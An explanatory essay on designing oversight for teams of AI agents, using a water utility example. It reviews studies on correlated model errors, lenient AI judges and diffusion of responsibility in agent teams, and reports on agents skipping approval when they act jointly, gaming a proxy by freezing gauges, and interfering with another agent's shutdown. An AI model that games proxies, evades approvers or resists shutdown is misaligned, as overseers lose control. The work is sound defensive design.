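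Turchin suggests that operators give the same task to two copies of an AI system, with the goal worded slightly differently for each, and turn both off if their plans differ radically. Some spacecraft similarly carry two or three computers because a single mistake could end the mission.

Comparing the two copies' plans should catch a fault that affects only one copy. It is less useful against an over-optimised proxy, because both copies are searching for the same high score. Suppose each copy independently has a 10% chance of finding the gauge-freezing trick on a given day. Their plans differ on 18% of days, and both copies freeze the gauges on 1%. If a stronger search raises the chance to 90%, their plans still differ on 18% of days, but both copies now freeze the gauges on 81%, which triggers no alarm because their plans match.

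### How often models make the same mistake

Agents can also fail together without colluding, by making the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using models' recorded answers to multiple-choice exam questions. One dataset covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

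Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in the other. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would show by chance. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the overlap in mistakes rose with capability.

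They also had nine models judge other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions, while the small model scored 41%. An AI approver may be most lenient towards the mistakes it would have made itself.

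The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but was often outvoted.

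Some of this overlap comes from the questions themselves, since a tempting wrong option can mislead many models at once. A bad plan that looks cheap and keeps every gauge in its band could mislead the water company's agents in the same way.

### What another approver adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

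Here φ is the average correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Kohli asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. A hundred models with the same correlation would be worth about 2.5, and no number of them could exceed 2.6. On a different task, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

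A designer also needs to know how often every approver will miss the same bad plan. If two approvers each miss a fraction p of bad plans, the chance that both miss one is

p² + φ × p × (1 − p).

If each approver misses 10% of bad plans (p = 10%), two independent approvers would both miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, they both miss about 4.5%. The second approver still cuts the risk by more than half, compared with nine-tenths if the two were independent.

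All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so a panel should do better on clearer questions. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

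The overlap is more dangerous when the planner keeps submitting plans. If the two approvers miss 4.5% of bad plans and the planner submits 20 unrelated bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 60%, compared with 18% if the approvers were independent. The company should therefore treat repeated rejections as a reason to stop the planner.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

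Dividing the work can also create failures that a single agent would avoid. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each software team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running the same model.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which target to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 to meet the first target. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

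The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with the next two models, and 5 points or less with the other two. On another task, building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another.

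Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, similar to the social shirking Sagan described among guards. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. An agent that noticed harm outside its own module might pass the problem on, explain it away or ignore it. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

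The researchers also tested something close to the separate approver that many designers propose. A reviewer had to approve each module before its coder could finish it. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager, and in some versions it had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

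Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead could change any file to fix a problem and had to make sure the finished system met the safety goal. The researchers also tried having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. The table compares these changes with the ordinary team, averaged across the models.

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
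|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

Adding a lead helped because the lead had both the duty to test the whole system and the power to repair it. The specification had little effect on testing, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own module, which may be why combining it with a lead worked best. In a further set of consulting tasks, an ethics lead from outside the chain of command had a similar effect on the model with the clearest gap.

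A program that treats every patient would get a perfect safety score, so these results measure how cautious the teams were, not how good their programs were. The agents were also meant to cooperate, so the study is evidence about neglect, not collusion. But neglect would be enough to empty the water company's tanks. One reviewer approves a gauge service at dawn because gauges need servicing. Another approves a day without pumping because the tanks are at 85%. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but nobody checks their combined effect.

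*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found a related problem among agents that each served a different person. Across 77 scenarios involving shared budgets, calendars and bookings, the teams did worse overall than one agent acting for everybody. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a team lead improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice.

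### Agents that defer alone but not together

A group can also be harder to stop than its members. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the model in which an uncertain robot waits for a person's approval. If an agent's beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β,

where β measures how error-prone the person is.

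Suppose σ is 2 and β is 1, so the limit is 2. One agent could open a new valve and another could start a new pump. Each expects its action alone to be worth 1, so each would wait for approval. But if doing both adds a bonus of 2, each action is worth 3 once the other agent has acted. This exceeds the limit, so an agent that expects the other to act has no reason to wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the values of the two actions just add up, but few teams do work with such independent parts.

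AI agents may also interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that they did so in 38.3% of multi-agent runs in a September 2026 study of 17 models, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These controlled experiments don't show that agents could defeat a well-built shutdown switch, but they are a good reason not to give agents control of it.

### Choosing the approvers and placing the stop

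The company should choose approvers from different developers, trained on different data where possible. Sharing a developer has only a small effect, which suggests that this will not be enough, so the company should also measure the overlap. It could write 100 bad plans, including some that involve frozen gauges, slightly falsified readings and false contamination warnings, and see which ones each model approves.

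Suppose the best model misses 10 bad plans. Another model also misses 10, but 8 are the same plans, so the pair would let 8 through. A weaker model misses 15, but only 2 are the same, so it is the better second approver. As with human key-holders, at least one approver should read the float gauge instead of the control-room display, to guard against common-cause failure.

One approver should be accountable for the whole plan. It should test the schedule, the gauge settings and the pump commands together, and have the power to change any of them. A named person at the company should answer for the approver's decisions. The other agents can then hold vetoes without anyone assuming that someone else has done the full check.

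Any agent, any operator or the float switch should be able to stop the agents without a vote by switching the pumps to the fixed schedule, through a relay that no agent can block or reset. If each of five agents raises a false alarm on 2% of days, independently of the others, the schedule will take over needlessly on about one day in ten. At €16 a time, that costs the company an average of about €1.50 a day.
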